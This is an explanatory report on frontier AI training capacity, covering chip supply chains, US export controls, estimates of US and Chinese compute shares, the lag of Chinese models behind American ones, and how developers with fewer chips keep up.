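# Can frontier AI training capacity stay in one country's firms, and which policies would keep their priority access to chips?

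## What is frontier training capacity, and who makes it?

Developers train an AI model by running a very large amount of arithmetic on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers are good. The computing power this takes is called compute. Frontier training capacity is enough compute, with the electricity and networking to run it, to train a model as strong as the best that now exists. The amount required keeps rising, so a cluster of chips that led the world in 2024 would be modest today.

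At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined rated speed of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, the field's standard chip for comparison, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The data centers holding them had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York state's peak demand. American companies own most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the most important parts. Governments now argue over whether that arrangement can last and who should get the next chips first.

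### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations. Nearly all of a modern model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are all accelerators. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts, according to the company's specifications.

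AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, then repeats the process many times. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Copies of a finished model can run in different cities without communicating with each other. Training is harder to spread out because each chip handles a share of the data or holds a share of the model, and the chips have to combine their results before the next round of adjustments can begin. One slow connection can hold up thousands of processors, so developers build clusters, which are large groups of accelerators joined by very fast networks. A single rack of Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 GPUs, and a large cluster contains many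 such racks.

Frontier training needs many chips because one chip would take far too long. Leading developers had reached training runs of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2025. One H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI work, so it would need about 1,600 years to finish such a run. A hundred thousand H100s at the same speed would need about six days, though real runs fall well short of rated speed and take weeks or months. Memory also sets a minimum number of chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill more than twelve H100s, even before counting the working data that training adds.

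A hundred thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. That gives about 140 megawatts, which fits Stanford HAI's finding that training xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth each required more than 100 megawatts. Sites have since grown much larger. In November 2026 the largest was the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its site estimates mostly on satellite images and permits, and expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By its count, the most computing power at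 any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of such sites at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

A site's full power may not go into one training run, because operators divide their buildings among many jobs and customers. Google, for instance, splits its chips between its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Stanford HAI notes that serving a popular model can, within months, use more energy than training it did. A count of all the accelerators a company or country holds therefore overstates its frontier training capacity, and companies do not publish the true figure.

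### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI converts any stock of chips into H100-equivalents: it divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. (For chips that cannot work in 8 bits it uses 16-bit speeds.)

The word "dense" matters. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but with an asterisk. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern, and a footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2024) gives half the speed without it. The dense figure is thus 1,979. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists Google's recent accelerator at 4,614, so the conversion runs:

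4,614 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.33

One TPU7x counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A full pod of 9,216 chips, the largest unit Google links together in this way, counts as about 21,500. Dividing by the H100's advertised 3,958 teraflops would have halved both figures.

H100-equivalents measure only rated speed, so they are better for comparing totals than for judging who could train which models. The conversion leaves out memory, although a TPU7x has more than twice as much as an H100. It also counts a hundred thousand chips spread over ten cities the same as a hundred thousand in one cluster, although only the cluster is well suited to a large training run.

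### From design to data center

Nvidia designs its accelerators largely in California and owns no chip factories. Its main American competitors in accelerator design, AMD, Google and Amazon, do not own any either. Together, these four companies use most of the world's supply of the specialised parts described below.

The factory that turns the design into a chip needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon (a wafer). The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes. Makers of processors and makers of advanced memory both buy these machines.

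The next step is fabrication, in which the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) builds up the circuits layer by layer on the wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, both for Nvidia and for its competitors. Most of this work happens in Taiwan, though TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025. The process is slow. Epoch AI assumes in its modelling that a processor wafer enters the supply chain about twelve weeks before the finished chip is sold.

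Each accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. The amount per chip has grown quickly, from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in its B300. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American designs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

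Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part. The manufacturer sets the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more and far shorter connections than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) and controls essentially all CoWoS capacity. Other companies, including ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, also package and test chips.

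Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. The racks go to a data center, where the operator supplies power, cooling and the network. Chip companies often book a sale when the chips reach the server assembler, so a chip counted as sold may not start running until weeks or months later.

The supply chain is therefore most concentrated in the middle. One firm makes the essential lithography machines, one firm does nearly all the fabrication and the most advanced packaging, and three make the memory. Design is less concentrated, though Nvidia's chips still account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Running data centers is less concentrated still, with dozens of smaller cloud companies operating alongside the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The step in shortest supply has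 changed from year to year.

### How export control works

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or, once it is there, to transfer it to another country or buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on which items need a license, decides applications and investigates violations. Its decisions depend on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips, BIS sets its thresholds mainly in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each sale. BIS's *Revision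 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

US export rules can also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), an item made abroad is subject to US export rules if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, and chip designers depend on American software, so an accelerator made in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia can fall under these rules. The seller must still check the item, destination, buyer and use to determine whether the sale needs a license. In December 2024, BIS added more FDP rules for chipmaking equipment and new controls on high-bandwidth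 memory. Foreign firms comply largely because they cannot easily do without American tools and customers.

### Four senses of "in one country"

When people say a country "has" a certain amount of AI compute, they may mean any of four things. Location is where the chips are, and the host government can inspect the building, tax it or cut off its electricity. Ownership is the right to choose who can rent the chips and to collect the rent. Use refers to whose models the chips train and run. Legal control over supply is the power to stop the next shipment of chips, and a country can have it without any of the other three. The United States has this power, and so do the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could each halt exports of something the whole supply chain needs.

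Published figures usually cover only one of these. Epoch AI's ownership data list rented chips under the cloud company, not the lab that rents them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented the vast majority of their compute. The data also do not record where the chips are. Their "China" category includes chips that Chinese companies own, but not those they rent abroad.

An American cloud company may own a data center in the United Arab Emirates and rent it to a lab in San Francisco or a ministry in Abu Dhabi. The US government has legal control over the supply of chips to that data center, even though the owner is American. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 restored license requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exemption for US-headquartered buyers applies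 to a separate list of five countries. Once the chips are running, though, the Emirati authorities have more immediate power over them, and the US government has to work through the American owner.

The result is different for Stargate UAE, a similar but real site. G42, an Emirati company, owns it and OpenAI uses it, so the foreign and American roles are partly reversed. Epoch AI projected that the site would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. American control over chip supply has already affected G42's business. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, US pressure made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms in 2024 to keep its access to Nvidia chips.

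ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the opposite case. It arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud operator called Aolani (Tom's Hardware, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). The chips' location is Malaysia, their owner operates under a Cayman Islands holding company, and their user is Chinese. If ByteDance had tried to buy the chips for a Malaysian subsidiary, the seller would have needed a US license. Since November 2023, the license requirement has covered exports to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies as well as exports to China itself, which BIS guidance confirmed in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Renting from a non-Chinese owner avoided the requirement, and Nvidia said the deal complied with US rules.

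The November 2026 rule closes much of that gap. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule requires a license to supply any data center, in any country, that provides more than 12 million units of combined TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another country under US arms embargo. The Malaysian cluster would have more than forty times that much even if its Blackwell chips were no faster than H100s. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and that operators must now look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts social media companies' recommendation systems, so ByteDance may be able to keep renting chips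 used only to recommend videos to TikTok's users.

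## How concentrated is AI computing power today?

The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In other counts, the American share is within a few percentage points of this, but China's ranges from 5% to 15%. The American share is thus five to fourteen times China's. Much of the variation comes from what each count leaves out.

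### Three ways to count

Epoch AI has published three counts of the world's AI chips:

| Count | Date | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | Where the chips went | 72% | About 10% |
| Chip ownership | End of 2025 | Which companies own the chips | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% |
| Cluster survey | May 2025 | Where known clusters stand | About 75% | 15% |

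The import count, released in October 2026, relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan. Almost every chip has to cross a border to reach its data center, and customs offices record where it goes. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes for itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, also gives China's share by number of chips, which is about 18%, much higher than its share of computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

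Customs records can be badly wrong about particular trade routes. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, about a sixth as much. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds the gap consistent with smuggling.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it runs repeated simulations with plausible values for total sales and each company's share, then reports the median and a range. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. Its own TPUs make up almost 4 million of those, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million,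 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own less AI computing power than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

The ownership and import figures for the United States are almost the same by coincidence. The 71% covers chips that the five hyperscalers own anywhere in the world, including in their European and Asian data centers, while the 72% covers chips that went to the United States, whoever owns them. American firms as a whole own more than 71%. The two data centers that the AI developer xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which adds nearly three percentage points, and smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave raise the share further.

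The cluster survey is older and rougher. Researchers listed individual clusters and often estimated a site's speed from its announced power or a chip count in the press. Such inputs can be ambiguous. For one planned French campus, Epoch AI could not tell whether "500,000 chips" meant single GPUs or units of two. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the same institute's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the survey covers only part of China's systems and China publishes little about them. China's share could still be below 15%, because any American clusters the survey missed would inflate every other country's share. Some of the drop from 15% to 10% is probably real, because American companies have bought a great many chips since May 2025.

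A separate estimate supports the American figure. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that more than 70% of the world's deployed AI compute is under US control. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data on chips and data centers.

### China's share, step by step

The ownership count for China is half the import count, mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Chinese companies owned just over 5% of them, or about 1 million. That includes Nvidia and AMD chips they bought legally and Huawei's Ascend chips. Ascend chips overtook Nvidia's as China's main source of rated computing power during 2025, after official Nvidia exports to China paused.

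Smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, on Epoch AI's median estimate, which it built largely from criminal indictments and press investigations. These chips are already in the world sales total under other owners' names, so moving them to China raises its share without changing the total:

(1.0 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 20 million ≈ 8%

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's share could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 13%. The choice of world total matters much less. With the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reported for the same date, the middle estimate would be about 9%.

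The import figure of about 10% falls inside that range. The remaining gap could come from the import data's later end date or from foreign-owned chips inside China. The import data probably already include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs recorded billions of dollars of servers that Malaysia did not. Adding the smuggling estimate to the 10% would therefore probably count some chips twice.

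Other estimates of smuggling fall on both sides of Epoch AI's median. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. This is a count of chips, so the figure could be larger in H100-equivalents. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. This estimate may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

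None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips, for instance, count as Malaysian in the import data. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they equal about 90,000 H100s, or less than half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Chinese firms would need about seven such clusters to gain as much computing power as they get from smuggling, by the median estimate.

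Some chips that have left the factory for China are not in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so this stockpile is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. A count that treated Hong Kong as part of China would include these chips, although nobody could yet train a model on them.

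With smuggled chips included, Chinese companies held about 8% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and American companies held at least 74%, a ratio of about nine to one in favor of American companies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses the same ratio.

### Is the American share rising?

The American share of new AI compute has risen, at least recently. The United States took 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 reports, against 72% for the whole period since 2022. If the 72% runs to the middle of 2026, and those six months added between a third and a half of all the compute since 2022, as the growth rates below suggest, the American share up to the end of 2025 was between 66% and 69%. Ownership data also suggest a rise. The five hyperscalers' share grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the share that Chinese companies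 legally own fell.

The 75% in the May 2025 cluster survey and the 72% in the October 2026 import data come from different methods, so the gap between them does not show that the American share fell. Only figures from the same dataset can show a trend. Even the import figures quoted here compare one half-year with a long average, so they do not show whether the share rose steadily or dipped along the way.

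National shares of AI computing power can change quickly because the total is growing so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's installed AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of it is less than a year old, and a country that stopped buying chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share within a year, even if it kept all the chips it had.

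Sales have been growing more slowly than the installed total. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, growth in the installed total will slow towards the same rate, from doubling every seven months to every nine. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That is more than China's stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

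### The largest sites

For training, the size of individual sites matters as well as the national total. As of July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centers that were running or under construction. They had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, and only three of the top 60 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Nearly three-quarters of the world's compute is in smaller or less visible sites outside the survey.

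The best-studied Chinese site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its computing capacity. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, then used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They left out the northern part of the campus, where the buildings have too little cooling for modern AI servers. They estimated that the four remaining buildings have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower, moving fans and other signs suggested that the campus was running, and they judged three of the four buildings to be in use.

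Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips were inside by assuming that each building held the models Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. For the three working buildings, they estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each rated at 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

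The largest AI data center in the world by computing power is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which SpaceX has owned since it bought xAI. Horinger has about 7% of its capacity, and would have only about an eighth even at the top of Horinger's estimated range. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found just two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and one run by the company VNET at Bayin Ulanqab. ByteDance's rented cluster in Malaysia is about the same size as Horinger.

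A Chinese site much larger than these may exist. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. One gigawatt is more than three times Horinger's power capacity. The report would be consistent with Cottier and Bye's findings if only a small part of the site is running, but their search may also have missed it.

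Comparisons of electric power make China look closer to the United States than comparisons of computing power do, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the largest in the world by power, has less than four times as much power as China's Horinger campus, while Colossus 2 has about fourteen times as much computing power as Horinger. National power totals also make the gap look smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data center capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. These totals also include data centers that do ordinary computing such as web hosting and storage. Estimates of Chinese capacity are especially unreliable. The published ones differ by a factor of 15, partly because several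 of the largest data center landlords are private companies that publish no accounts.

### How much the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This covers all their work, including research and answering users, so the share available for training is smaller still.

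The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data center capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the estimate for all of China, including smuggled chips. Anthropic probably had 1 million or more, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Together the three companies used between 20% and 30% of the chips in operation. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long it takes to put new chips into operation. If it takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, compared with about 12 million if it takes six.

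The computing power of the labs at Google and Meta is harder to measure. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent's chips, which would give the two labs together about 15% of the world total. The world's remaining AI computing power serves smaller developers, open-weight models and uses such as image generation, robotics and biology.

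All five of these developers are American. No matching estimate exists for Chinese labs because the ownership data group all Chinese buyers together. It is therefore unclear whether China's computing power is spread over many companies or whether one or two hold enough to train a frontier model.

The leading labs' share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world total tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both grew fourfold a year and the world total kept tripling, their combined share would double in about two and a half years. Labs can also gain share by renting competitors' capacity. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data center (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

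## Does having the most compute keep a country's models ahead?

American companies have built every frontier AI model since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, although American companies own about nine times as much AI compute. More compute helps developers build stronger models, but even a very large advantage in compute has so far given the United States only a short lead.

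### What more compute buys

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its average error is called the loss. More compute lets a developer train a model with more parameters on more text, and the loss falls in a fairly regular way, though each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

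The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. This also takes compute, because the model may need many attempts at each problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

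Labs also need compute for research. They test new training methods by training models with them, often small ones, and those experiments compete for the same chips. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for cluster time to find out whether their ideas work. AI systems now do some of the engineering, and each running copy needs chips, so a lab with twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies.

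### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical procedure assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best fit the observed results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

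Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. In data through December 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026 range from about four to eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. That score put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, have been four months behind closed models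 on average since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The model looked weaker in the center's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report.

Some Chinese estimates are much lower. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. The state newspaper also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm, which found that the performance gap shrank from 15% early in the year to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. A percentage gap is hard to convert into months because scores bunch together as models near the top of a test. The measured lag also depends on the test. Kimi K3 was less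 than two months behind on testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

In late 2026, Chinese models appear to lag U.S. models by four to nine months. The nine-month estimate comes from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published at the end of November, and a rough check supports it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations on April 7, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. Unless a Chinese model has matched that score since July, the lag in early December was at least eight months.

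All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. China may need longer than that to reach today's American level. scaling01 projected from the trend in Chinese scores that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before its release.

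### Why a ninefold lead is worth only months

Differences in training compute do not translate directly into differences in capability. Epoch AI's figures for five well-known models show how loose the link is:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139 |
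| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored five points lower, a gain the frontier usually makes in about four months. It used a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and scored much higher. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but most of these differences would remain even if the figures were far off.

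Countries with less compute can catch up to today's leading models mainly because training methods keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. In one, the compute needed halves every eight months. In the other two, efficiency rises about threefold and about fourfold a year. At threefold a year, efficiency rises ninefold in two years, so a country with a ninth of the compute could match today's American models by then without buying more chips.

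China is also buying and making more chips, which shortens the wait. Researchers combine the two kinds of growth in a measure called effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes a gain in effective compute as the increase in scale that would have given the same performance without any innovation. Suppose both countries have equally good algorithms, which improve threefold a year, and both countries' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the world's average rate since 2022. Effective compute then grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9-fold a year. China's effective compute today equals what the United States had when it had a ninth of its current amount:

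log 9 ÷ log 9.9 ≈ 0.96 years, or 11.5 months

The other two efficiency estimates give 10 and 12 months. Further increases in the American compute lead have diminishing returns. Doubling it to eighteen to one would add less than four months.

The calculated lag is still longer than the seven months Epoch AI measured. One possible explanation is that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute each lab can use. American compute is divided among several frontier labs and many other users, so the gap between the largest Chinese developer and its closest American rival may be less than ninefold. Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models.

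### How developers with fewer chips keep up

Better algorithms can improve a model with little extra training compute. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scored eight points higher than its V3 model from that March, with only about 12% more training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. That gain equals about seven months of frontier progress, made in six months. Part of it came from having the model reason at length before answering, which makes each answer more expensive. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence thinks American labs generally use plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as they can, while Chinese firms accept somewhat weaker models in return for efficiency.

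However, good algorithms may help large developers most. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* summarizes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 that found the same pattern. A Chinese lab with less compute may therefore gain less from copying an American method. Shortages also raise costs. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) concluded that weaker hardware and software would not stop Chinese developers from training frontier models, but would make it much more expensive.

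**Distillation** is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer collects the strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, or has the strong model grade its own model's work. This gives the developer some of the benefit of the compute used to train the stronger model, for the price of the queries. Scaling01 notes that Anthropic has several times traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese labs. Nobody outside those labs knows how much it helped them. Scaling01 also found that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025. Distillation would explain that, but so would tuning models to well-known tests, or the greater ease of repeating an advance than making it first. Distillation works only on models that the developer can query, so American labs can limit it by policing accounts or keeping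 their best models private.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it, adapt it and build on it without paying for the original training. Chinese developers lead the market for these open-weight models, according to ORF (2026), an Indian think tank. Their models have many users abroad. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, since many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

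American companies also use Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to the news site The Record. The models attract such companies because they are cheap and easy to customize. A company that runs a Chinese model in an American data center still needs American compute, but it does not pay an American lab for the model. Widespread use of Chinese models could therefore reduce the revenue that funds American training runs, even if the chips stay in the United States.

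**Training across distant sites.** A country without one huge cluster could try to combine several smaller ones. Long-distance links are too slow for ordinary training, but newer methods reduce the data exchanged by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and repeat the process. When Covenant-72B was released in March 2026, it was the largest run of this kind over the ordinary internet. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and an eighth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

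A company with fast private links between its data centers can train one model across several of them, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. Such links could help a Chinese company that has enough chips but in scattered places, though they would not increase China's total number of chips.

### Could AI-driven research widen the gap?

AI that speeds up AI research could make a compute lead more valuable. The leading labs have the strongest models first and the most chips to run them as researchers. Better research leads to better models, which can then do more research. Revenue growth could have a similar effect by providing more money for compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

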